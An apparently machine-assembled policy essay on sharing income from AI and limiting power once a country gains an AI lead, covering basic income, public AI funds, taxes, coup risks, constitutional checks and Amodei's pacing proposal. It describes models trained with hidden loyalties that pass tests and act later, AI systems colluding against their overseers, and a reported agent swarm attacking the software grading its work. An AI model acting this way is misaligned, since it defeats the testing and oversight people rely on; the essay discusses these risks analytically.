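A universal basic income is a regular payment to every person, whether or not they work. In a post quoted by Columbia Gorge News, Elon Musk goes further and wants a "universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government". Amodei would pay for a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains.

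The most common worry is that people would stop working. In one of the largest American trials, which OpenAI's Sam Altman helped to fund, Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked roughly one or two hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, and economists found no fall in overall employment, though more people worked part time. Neither case shows what people would do with a large payment they expected to receive for life. If AI had already made jobs scarce, a government might not mind if some people chose not to compete for them.

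Cost is the harder problem. Dynan and colleagues calculate that giving each person $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for someone living alone, would cost over $5 trillion. That is nearly everything the federal government now spends apart from defense and interest. Paying for it by abolishing existing benefits would hurt many poor, elderly and disabled people, because the same money would be spread over everyone.

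In the example, the country can afford a basic income. A tax of one seventh on capital income raises 20 units, which gives each household 0.2. The bottom half's income rises from 15 to 25, twice what it was before AI. The middle group ends up with 59 and the top ten with 116, still more than double what they started with. So a basic income that looks impossible today could become affordable if the boom happens and Congress taxes the gains.

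Cash also doesn't replace the other things people get from work. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 67% thought a future in which robots did most jobs would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity, and 21% thought it would be mostly good. Asked how people should get an income in such a future, 39% chose a guaranteed public job, 31% a universal payment, and 6% no general help from the government.

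### Public and citizen ownership

The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Bernie Sanders introduced in June, would give the public half ownership of the country's largest AI companies through a one-time 50% tax paid in stock. Sanders argues that AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity", so humanity should benefit from the wealth, Thomson Reuters reports. A seven-member commission would hold and vote the shares, according to Newsday. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, according to his Senate office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

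Columbia Gorge News calculates that paying out 5% of that each year would give every American about $1,045, which is close to an Alaskan dividend and about 7% of the $15,000 basic income. Young companies that are still investing heavily rarely pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise even that much.

Trump likes the general idea of giving the public a stake in AI companies. Speaking about the public in June, he told reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) found that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans shares in AI companies. In July, OpenAI offered the government 5% of its stock, according to a Financial Times story summarised in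 UNN's *OpenAI Offers to Transfer 5% of Shares to the Trump Administration*. At the $850 billion valuation Stan gives, the stake would have been worth about $125 per American.

Owning one seventh of all capital would bring the public the same 20 units as taxing capital income at one seventh. Dynan and colleagues give several reasons why ownership might still be better. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax, but giving up a public stake would meet more legal and political resistance. Companies work hard to reduce their taxable profits, which lowers tax revenue but leaves more for shareholders, who would include the public. People may also feel that they have earned a dividend but not a benefit.

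These advantages depend on getting the shares early or cheaply. In the example, one seventh of the capital earns about 7 units before the boom and 20 after it. If the government waits and buys at the market price, the sellers keep most of the gain. A company may also gain much of its value before it sells shares to the public. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that the portion of American corporate capital in privately held firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

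The public's income also depends on which companies it owns. If the largest AI companies earned 40 of the 140 units of capital income, a half stake in them would bring in the full 20. If competition kept AI cheap and most of the profit went to the banks, retailers and manufacturers that use it, the AI companies might earn only 10. The public would then receive 5 units, and the bottom half of households would get 2.5. A fund that held shares across the whole stock market would avoid this risk.

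Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind the Norwegian and Alaskan funds that Sanders cites as models. Those funds get most of their money from oil that the state owned before anyone pumped it, while the value of an AI company depends on forecasts of profits that may never arrive. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic want the government as a shareholder to insure themselves against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make money. This suspicion seems reasonable, because a government whose citizens were waiting for AI dividends would have a new reason to keep cheap Chinese models out of the country, even when American customers would be better off with them. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American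 Democracy*, reply that critics of government stakes overlook the "civic dividends" of such stakes.

Individual accounts would give the shares to people directly. Congress created a version in 2025, with $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic wants to expand the accounts towards covering all working-age adults and fund them partly with stock in AI companies. The accounts would be slow to help, since $1,000 growing at 7% a year is worth only about $3,400 after 18 years. Anthropic concedes that they can't make up for jobs that disappear soon, and gives their slow growth as a reason to start now. The accounts would also need a rule on whether people could sell their shares. Allowing sales would give people real control over their wealth, but many might soon sell everything.

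### Taxes on AI

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposes a public wealth fund, a four-day week and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), a tax on robots. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* advises readers to be wary of a company's plan for its own industry but to take this one seriously, because governments have produced nothing as comprehensive. Anthropic's list of possible taxes includes one on AI use, measured in computing power, revenue or tokens (the pieces of text a model processes).

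A tax on AI use makes AI more expensive compared with workers, so companies replace workers more slowly. It also slows uses that nobody wants to slow, such as checking hospital scans, and American companies would pay a cost that their Chinese competitors didn't. A tax on profits interferes less with how companies use AI, but companies can move profits abroad, and a special rate for AI companies would require a legal definition of an AI company. Writing that definition was already hard when only a few laboratories made models, and it gets harder as AI becomes part of almost every business.

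Economists have suggested broader taxes that don't depend on the definition. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whom Dynan and colleagues cite, expect capital's share of income to approach 100%, so they expect governments to tax consumption more. A consumption tax that exempted ordinary amounts of spending would fall mainly on wealthy owners. Countries usually refund consumption taxes on exports and charge them on imports, so the tax would also do less harm to companies competing with China.

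The tax system favours machines over workers. Dynan and colleagues put the tax rate on the returns from new equipment at around 6%, while payroll taxes account for roughly 15% of the cost of employing someone. Abolishing payroll taxes would make workers cheaper to employ, but Social Security would then depend on general revenue, and retirees might find it harder to defend as a benefit they had paid for.

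In the example, how the government spends the money matters much more to the bottom half of households than which tax raises it. Suppose a tax on AI use raises 20 units and companies pass all of it on to customers, who pay in proportion to their incomes. The bottom half pays 1.5. If the government divides the money equally, they get 10 back and end up with 23.5, nearly as much as under the tax on capital income. If the government spends it on subsidies for data centers, they end up with 13.5 plus whatever jobs the data centers create.

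### Protecting jobs, or work itself

Unions can sometimes block a technology that threatens their members. In February 2025, dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract that raises their pay by about 62% and bars fully automated terminals. Trump supported them, although he wants America to lead the world in AI. The dockworkers' union has unusual power because a strike would stop a large part of the country's trade. Call-center workers, most of whom have no union, lack that kind of power.

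Governments can also pay employers to keep people. Anthropic proposes multi-year tax credits for companies that adopt AI and move their workers into substantially different roles. It admits that such credits can keep unproductive firms in business and attract fraud. Another Anthropic paper collects outside proposals, including one from the think tank American Compass to redirect college subsidies to employers who take on trainees. If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic would also support rules that slow the replacement of workers. The rules would have to cover every firm, because "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market". People give the same reason for not slowing down alone in the race with China, and it is a problem for these rules too, because American rules wouldn't apply to Chinese firms.

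Creating new jobs avoids some of these problems. In the 1930s two federal programs, the Civilian Conservation Corps and the Works Progress Administration, each employed about 3 million people out of a labor force of 50 million. The same proportion today would be about 10 million. Dynan and colleagues doubt that construction could absorb so many now, because it needs skilled labor and expensive machines. They prefer care for children and old people, which many families want but can't afford. Earlier retirement and shorter working weeks would spread the remaining jobs among more people. Creating and sharing jobs matters more if people need work for its own sake. In an experiment in a refugee camp, employment improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone did, and two thirds of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

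Protection usually reduces growth somewhat. Suppose it holds labor's share at 40% but national income reaches only 180. Total pay is then 72 instead of 60, and the bottom half gets 18. Workers as a group are better off as long as income exceeds 150. The gains may be very uneven, though, because people in protected jobs keep them while young people looking for their first job may find that nobody is hiring.

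### The example under each proposal

The table shows each group's total income before existing taxes and benefits. Cheap AI services have no separate row because the doubling of income already includes lower prices. For public ownership, the table assumes the government takes the shares without paying for them.

| Policy | Bottom 50 households | Middle 40 | Top 10 | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
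| Before AI | 12.5 | 32.5 | 55 | 100 |
| Growth with no new policy | 15 | 55 | 130 | 200 |
| Retraining that raises the bottom half's pay by a tenth | 16.5 | 55 | 130 | 201.5 |
| Cash for everyone from a one-seventh tax on capital income | 25 | 59 | 116 | 200 |
| Public ownership of one seventh of all capital | 25 | 59 | 116 | 200 |
| Public ownership of half the AI companies, if they earn only 10 | 17.5 | 56 | 126.5 | 200 |
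| Tax on AI use that customers pay, shared equally | 23.5 | 57.5 | 119 | 200 |
| Job protection with slower growth | 18 | 54 | 108 | 180 |

The rows with taxes assume that taxing capital doesn't slow growth, which it probably would. With the one-seventh tax and equal payments, the bottom half does at least as well as with no new policy even if national income reaches only 120. The middle group is much more sensitive to slower growth because it owns some capital, and it is worse off if the tax keeps national income below about 186. Those 40 households would therefore have good reason to ask how much a tax would slow growth, which economists can't yet say.

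## Proposals for power, liberty and shared purpose

A family could receive a generous share of the income from AI and still live under a government it could not remove. Dividing the income well also leaves open what officials may do with the best AI and what people want their country to become once it is rich.

To compare the proposals, suppose a democratic government learns that its AI has given it a decisive strategic advantage that will last two years. It could disarm its rivals, monitor everyone in its own country and write rules for the rest of the world. Before it acts, the legislature asks what it will refuse to do. Its refusals would be more revealing than its promises, since nearly any government would promise medical cures and economic growth.

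### Ruling without soldiers or officials

The refusals offer little protection if a few people can break them. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that he had disregarded an order to drag lawmakers out. Within hours, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon complied.

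As Amodei warns, an army of AI-controlled drones would remove this kind of protection. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, adds that a fully automated institution would have no employees to refuse unethical tasks or alert the public to abuses.

The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse and expose it. Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance of doing so. The chance that nobody does is then 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of people. That is about 0.004% for 1,000 people, 37% for 100 and 90% for ten. The true odds would differ, because real plotters choose loyal people and soldiers often wait to see what other soldiers do. If copies of one AI model replaced 990 of the 1,000 people, they wouldn't provide the same protection, because they have the same training and would probably all make the same choice.

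*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes how a small group might exploit this. A president or general could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could train models with a secret loyalty. Those models would pass every test, be installed in military robots and act on the loyalty later. Or a few people with sole access to the best models could use them to plan strategy, design weapons, break into computers and persuade the public, until they were strong enough to take over.

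People in the industry have had similar fears for years. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, objected to a company structure that would let Elon Musk "become a dictator" if he chose to. The political scientist Andy Hall quotes their memo on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

A plotter might not end up in charge, however. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post of *AI-enabled coups* notes that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because few people would be left to supervise it. A misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself. This risk should discourage a careful plotter, but a careless one who went ahead would endanger everyone else too.

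Plotters may also not need a loyal robot army. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, argues that a small group with a model as good at cyberattacks as Mythos could disrupt vital systems at an opportune moment. It predicts that other companies, and eventually open models, will reach comparable abilities. If so, keeping the best AI away from presidents and executives would address only part of the danger.

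### Dividing command

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to set rules against helping anyone seize power, to audit their models for secret loyalties, and to share the best systems with several parties. They want governments to oversee the developers more closely, adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

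A model that reliably refused to help with a coup could be a better safeguard than soldiers' consciences, since every copy would refuse. But a rule for when to refuse would be hard to write. In September 1993 President Boris Yeltsin dissolved the Russian parliament. The constitutional court ruled against him, the parliament voted to remove him, and in October his tanks shelled its building. An AI instructed to obey the constitution would presumably have followed the court and opposed Yeltsin, whom the United States supported. Whoever writes such a rule also gains influence over every future crisis, so it would be safer if the legislature approved it and the public could read it.

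Having several suppliers helps only if a plotter needs all of them. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 10% chance of serving a plotter. If the plotter needs all three, the chance of getting them is 0.1%. If any one is enough, the chance is 27%, which is worse than the 10% with a single supplier. An army gains little by buying drones from three companies if one company's drones could take the capital. It is better to require agreement among separate people or institutions before anyone can use the most dangerous systems.

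*The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AGI, argues that constitutions work by deterring people from abusing power. The idea goes back at least to the Greek historian Polybius, who thought the Roman Republic was stable because its consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each check the others, and not simply because Romans were virtuous.

Secrecy makes this harder to copy, but Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks it is possible even if governments treat AI as a matter of national security. He would divide power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outsiders. The main drawback is delay, because an attack could arrive before three institutions had agreed on a response. A sensible rule would probably let one official order a narrow defence but require wider agreement to launch an attack or to make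 any use of military AI at home.

### Can a constitution bind a superintelligence?

In *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh argue that the limits republics place on rulers should also apply to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote them as saying that superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods".

The argument builds on Deudney's earlier book *Bounding Power*, which Inoguchi (2008) called a "masterly contribution" to the revival of classical political theory. In it, Deudney argues that people are unsafe when nothing restrains their neighbours or when nothing restrains their ruler. Republics try to avoid both dangers by making powers restrain one another. In 1787, for example, the American states designed a union strong enough to keep the peace among them and divided its government so that it couldn't easily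 oppress them.

On this view, it would be dangerous for every country to build its own superintelligence without common rules, and also to trust a single owner or machine, however benevolent. The philosopher Philip Pettit, another republican in this sense, uses the example of a slave with a kind master. The slave may live comfortably but isn't free, because the master could change his mind at any time. People living under a kind superintelligence they couldn't overrule would be in much the same position.

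Constitutional checks work partly because the people on each side are about equally capable. Senators can understand what a president is doing and sometimes outmanoeuvre him, but they might not understand a superintelligence well enough to know when it had broken a rule. AI systems could check one another, but systems with similar training might make the same mistakes or cooperate against the people relying on them. The republican argument therefore seems most useful before anyone builds a superintelligence, as a reason to limit what a system can do alone while people can still overrule it. A government with a two-year advantage could refuse to give control of it to one person or to an AI that nobody can correct.

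### Practices that would spoil a victory

Many Americans want to win the AI competition with China so that they don't have to live as people do under the Chinese Communist Party. But an American government could use AI in some of the same ways as the Party, without any Chinese involvement. One way to decide which uses matter most is to ask whether they would let a government stay in power after most citizens wanted it gone. A system that follows every organiser, journalist and judge would help an unpopular president do that much more than a camera at a bank would.

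American law leaves room for such a system. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. But federal agencies have bought similar records from data brokers without a warrant. AI could search everyone's records at once, as it could the street-corner recordings that worry Amodei.

The same concerns led to a public dispute in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei wrote that such weapons "cannot be relied upon to exercise the critical judgment" of professional troops, according to Spill's *How to make sure AI doesn’t spy on us*. This objection weakens as AI improves, but the danger of a coup grows, because a general with reliable machines needs fewer soldiers. Even a perfectly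 accurate autonomous army would therefore need limits on who could command it.

It is also uncomfortable that a private company had to set the limits. Voters can't remove Anthropic's executives, and another company could accept the contract. Congress could set the same limits for every supplier.

Persuasion is harder to regulate because it is a normal part of politics. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 models about political issues. Training the models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make them less accurate. A later paper from Hackenburg's group, which Rendall and colleagues cite, found that AI systems could out-persuade expert humans. These experiments measured opinion change among willing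 participants, and a government campaign would compete with other messages. But a government could also hide its role in the campaign. People can distrust a vaccine chatbot that a health ministry runs openly, but if the ministry secretly adjusted the chatbots they already use, they couldn't tell whose argument they were hearing.

Governments also use software to make decisions about individuals. From 2016 to 2019, Australia used an automated scheme called Robodebt to raise unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people who had received welfare. The scheme relied on crude income averaging, which is much simpler than AI, yet many recipients found it very hard to prove that they owed nothing. The Stimson Center's *Don’t Tread on Me* warns that AI makes power "illegible to the public" and argues that identifiable people must remain in charge of decisions made with it. Spill adds that people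 need some recourse when an AI system rules against them. Both safeguards would have helped in Australia if the official in charge had time to review each case and authority to overturn the decision.

A government could go too far in refusing to use AI, however. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes dangers in both directions, drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong enough to restrain each other. AGI could push a country out of the corridor by giving the state too much power to watch and control people, or by leaving the state so weak, compared with companies and other groups that have AGI, that people stop regarding it as legitimate. For example, a tax office that couldn't use AI against companies that did would collect less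 from those companies and more from everybody else.

A government with a two-year lead in AI could reasonably use it to find tax fraud or defend hospitals from hackers. It should not use AI to monitor lawful political activity, secretly influence its own citizens, or make decisions about their freedom that they can't appeal. An American victory that led to these practices would resemble the outcome it was meant to prevent, even if Americans owned all the computers.

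### National greatness

A country that forbids certain practices must still decide what to do with its wealth. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska argue for using it to make the nation great. They say Silicon Valley has devoted too much talent to consumer apps and that engineers should help defend the country and take part in a national project. Naked Punch reads the book as tying a nation's sovereignty to its share of the world's compute. Karp runs Palantir, which sells software to armies and intelligence agencies and would benefit from such a project.

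The best argument for pursuing national greatness is that people will make sacrifices for something they share. Americans who got nothing material from the moon landing were proud of it, and a country that wanted to cure dementia or rebuild its cities might need the same feeling. Citizens may also need some loyalty to one another before they agree to share the gains from AI.

But greatness can mean almost anything, and when it means rank, it depends on other countries being lower. A government with a decisive advantage already ranks highest, so it would have achieved its aim on the first day. The aim would then offer no guidance for the other two years, except perhaps to make the advantage permanent.

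An admirer of the American founders could answer that restraint is part of greatness. George Washington gave up command of the army in 1783, when he might have used it to rule. This is a good reply, but it relies on a belief about how a republic should treat its citizens. A nationalist without that belief could want greatness just as much and accept anything that made the country stronger.

### Human dignity and responsibility

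The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal papal teaching letter, begins with the person instead of the nation. Its subject is "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on May 15, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII signed *Rerum Novarum*, which defended both private property and the right of industrial workers to organise and earn a decent wage. Leo XIV has said he chose his name partly because AI presents a challenge similar to the one Leo XIII addressed.

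In Catholic teaching, people have dignity because they are human, regardless of their abilities. The Vatican's 2025 note on AI applies this to intelligence and technical achievement, so a person would keep their full dignity even if AI outperformed them at everything. Pope Leo connects dignity with responsibility. In October he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure who was responsible for them (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026).

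Under this position, the government couldn't let a machine decide whom to kill or imprison, or treat people without jobs as a cost to reduce. People who aren't Catholic can accept both limits.

People who value dignity disagree about what it requires. Catholics and many secular liberals, for instance, both appeal to dignity on assisted dying and reach opposite conclusions. A government that used a decisive advantage to enforce one account of dignity could be very oppressive. Human oversight may also become a formality if an official has to approve a thousand decisions an hour. And if some AI systems turned out to have experiences, an aim that covered only people would leave them out. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests drafting a founding document for superintelligence that doesn't rest purely on human interests.

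### Many ways of life

Pluralists think the state should protect many ways of life without prescribing any. A monastery, a fishing village and a city where people spend most of their time with AI companions could all exist in the same country, as long as people could leave any of them. The state would still have to keep the peace, protect children, and make sure that nobody needed permission from a single company or official to make a living.

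*The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that pluralism is also a strategy for competing with China. America can beat China at the frontier, it argues, but not at centralization, because an authoritarian system already concentrates power and faces no domestic consequences for doing so. The essay therefore recommends that democracies spread control of AI widely, which an authoritarian government couldn't copy "without losing control".

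This is only partly convincing. China already lets several companies compete and publish their models while the Party still controls politics, so the country can evidently copy some technical plurality without adopting political plurality. The argument works better as a warning to Americans that centralizing AI to win would give up something they were trying to defend.

Pluralism also can't be neutral about everything. Someone has to decide whether parents may have an AI raise their child in a single ideology, or whether an adult may choose an AI companion designed to keep them from leaving. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay itself rules out giving unverified strangers AI that could help them make a pathogen. As AI makes individuals more powerful, a pluralist state may have to forbid more to keep anyone from destroying everyone else.

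A pluralist government with a two-year advantage in AI would refuse to impose a religion, an economic system or a set of cultural values, at home or abroad. It would find it harder to decide how to treat a foreign government that denied its own people a choice in these matters. Leaving that government alone would protect variety among countries but allow it to suppress variety among its own people.

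### Keeping options open

The philosopher William MacAskill, now at Forethought, doubts that anyone today knows enough to choose a final aim. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he points out that earlier generations were confident in their views on slavery and the status of women, and were badly wrong. If they had been able to make their values permanent, people would still be living under them. He therefore favours a world that can keep exploring moral ideas, and discusses a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and can debate what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible.

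In *Radical Optionality*, LawAI's Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock apply a related idea to policy. The essay begins with the dilemma that too much regulation could mean losing AI's benefits, while too little could be disastrous. Keeping options open is a way to act sensibly before anyone knows which mistake is worse.

The main objection is that somebody would have to keep the options open by force. If a country wanted to build a dangerous superintelligence during the long reflection, others would need powerful, lasting institutions to stop it. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", because people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in of values. The people running those institutions might also prolong the reflection to keep their positions.

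Deliberation may not lead to agreement either. People have argued about religion for thousands of years without agreeing. A rich minority or a persuasive AI could also dominate the debate. Waiting has downsides too, but most are avoidable because, for example, a government can release a cancer drug without deciding what humanity should ultimately become.

Two years is far too short for a long reflection. The government could still refuse to do anything its successors couldn't undo, and use the time to set up a process that other people could continue. Rendall and colleagues list MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026) among proposals for restricting superintelligence internationally. For a government that wants to keep options open, an international agreement has an advantage over a national order, because more people would have to agree before an option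 could be closed off.

These answers to some of the choices the government would face are inferred from the four positions, and supporters of each position might dispute some of them.

| Possible use of the advantage | National greatness | Human dignity | Pluralism | Keeping options open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a surprise attack | Allowed if likely to work | Refused | Refused | Refused |
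| Let AI weapons choose whom to kill | Allowed if they work | Refused | Unclear | Unclear |
| Secretly influence voters abroad | Allowed | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Stop every other country from building superintelligence | Allowed | Unclear | Only under shared rules | Possibly required |
| Keep sole control after the two years | Allowed | Unclear | Refused | Refused |

People who care about dignity, pluralism or keeping options open could agree to reject surprise attacks and secret propaganda even if they disagreed about what life is for. They would disagree more about whether to stop other countries from building superintelligence. A government that did nothing might face a hostile superintelligence in two years, or one that nobody could control, but stopping every other country would make it the ruler of the world in the most important respect.

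### People who had no vote

About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States. They can't vote in its elections, but an American government with a decisive advantage could decide whether their countries kept an army, what their companies could build and perhaps who governed them.

Some philosophers think that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Taken literally, this would give foreigners a vote on most American laws, since American interest rates and farm subsidies affect them too. Others think a government's first duty is to its own citizens. But even they usually accept that it mustn't harm foreigners or take what belongs to them, which is enough to create some obligations here. If the winner forbids Brazil from building superintelligence, it takes an option away from Brazil. It would owe Brazilians something in return, such as access to the medicines and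 other benefits, and a voice in the rules they must obey.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was a bargain of this kind. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them. In return, they were to have access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than fifty years later, the nuclear powers still have their weapons. The treaty has probably helped to keep the number of nuclear states small, but its record on disarmament gives other countries a reason to want more than a promise from whoever wins in AI.

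Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy. This might persuade governments to join, but it would make a Kenyan patient's access to a cure depend on the Kenyan government's foreign policy. People under dictatorships would do worst, since they can't change their governments' policies. A winner that took their interests seriously would give away cures unconditionally and bargain only over things like chips and weapons.

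It would also share ways to keep AI under control. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains when a rival loses control of its superintelligence. The decision to share would be hardest for methods that also made the rival's AI more capable or more useful for repression.

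A rival that expects to lose everything has a reason to attack before the leading country's advantage is complete. A promise of restraint could help prevent that war only if the leading government made it before winning and the rival believed it. A promise that only the winner can enforce isn't very believable. Foreign inspectors in the data centers could make it more credible, as could a rule requiring other countries' consent to use the most dangerous systems. An American president would find either hard to accept, but a country that already required several of its own institutions to agree before using those systems would at least have practice in sharing control.

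## Policies that would connect the lead to aims

A country keeps a promise about AI, such as a promise to share control of it, only if a law, contract or treaty makes somebody responsible. Officials, companies and members of Congress proposed many such measures in the second half of 2026. Some would let American companies go as fast as they can, some would attach conditions to the lead, and others depend on an understanding with China. To judge whether a policy connects the lead to an aim, it helps to ask what the policy is for, who checks that people follow it, what happens when they don't, and how much it would shrink the lead.

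### Speed with few conditions

David Sacks has argued for speed more often than almost anyone. In June he put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). After Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their technology safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which set off the new interest in regulation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

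According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks wants product liability to discipline AI companies, and thinks those that are worried should slow down without asking the government for anything in return. Liability does little to reduce the lead, because nobody has to approve a model in advance, and it gives companies that expect lawsuits a reason to be careful.

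Liability works less well for the largest dangers, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If an AI made by a company worth $850 billion did $5 trillion of damage, the company would bear at most 17% of the loss, and the victims would bear the rest. A court also can't help if the damage is irreversible.

The best argument against slowing down comes from Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which makes AI-driven weapons and would profit from an arms race. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes him comparing the AI race with the Cold War. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, America could have caught up by building more of them. But AI helps build better AI, so a country that falls behind might never catch up.

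Brose could be right. In the earlier example of a nine-month lead, the rival closes the gap only if the leader's progress levels off. But China would first have to get ahead with about a ninth of America's compute. The process Brose describes, AI building better AI, is also Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down. They disagree about whether the first country to reach that point would still control what it had built.

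The administration has been stricter in practice than Sacks's comments suggest. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring government approval before the release of an advanced model would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. He was persuaded that this was necessary because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly by helping to build its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out an attack. Its targets included the AI company Hugging Face and the software that graded the agents' work. The attack did little damage, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet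 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps, which different people would have to carry out:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives outsiders, such as the testing organisation METR, roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, in a reply that Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, reproduces.
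2. *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need governments to help, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

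The second step is subject to Amodei's rule that democracies can slow only by the length of their lead, unless China slows down too.

This limit makes the plan much smaller than it first appears. The extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research is at least twice as long as the American lead in models. The rest of that time would have to come from China slowing down or America holding it back. Amodei pursues both in his November sequel, which supports talks with China while "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that the sequel also asks Congress for three bills to restrain China, including one on chip security.

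The sequel also proposes legislation on pacing. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block a dangerous model, even one that a company used only internally. To limit the speed of self-improvement, a company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own experiment, a 14-day wait, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if it continued throughout. Postponing a single training run by six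 weeks while other research continued would cause a delay of only two or three days. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. But they show that a rule that sounds like a three-month delay can produce a shorter or longer one.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in November but has since said he would support a pause if it came with a verifiable freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI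 pause on one condition*.

### Spending a lead of uncertain size

A rule that lets a country slow down only by the size of its lead requires someone to know that size. Suppose the best estimate is six months, but any value from three to nine months is equally likely. American companies agree to reach each level of capability four months later than they otherwise would, and China doesn't slow down. A negative number in the table means China is ahead.

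| Slowdown | Lead left if it was really 3 months | If it was 6 | If it was 9 | Chance that China gets ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 | 4 | 7 | 0% |
| 3 months | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0% |
| 4 months | −1 | 2 | 5 | 17% |
| 5 months | −2 | 1 | 4 | 33% |
| 6 months | −3 | 0 | 3 | 50% |

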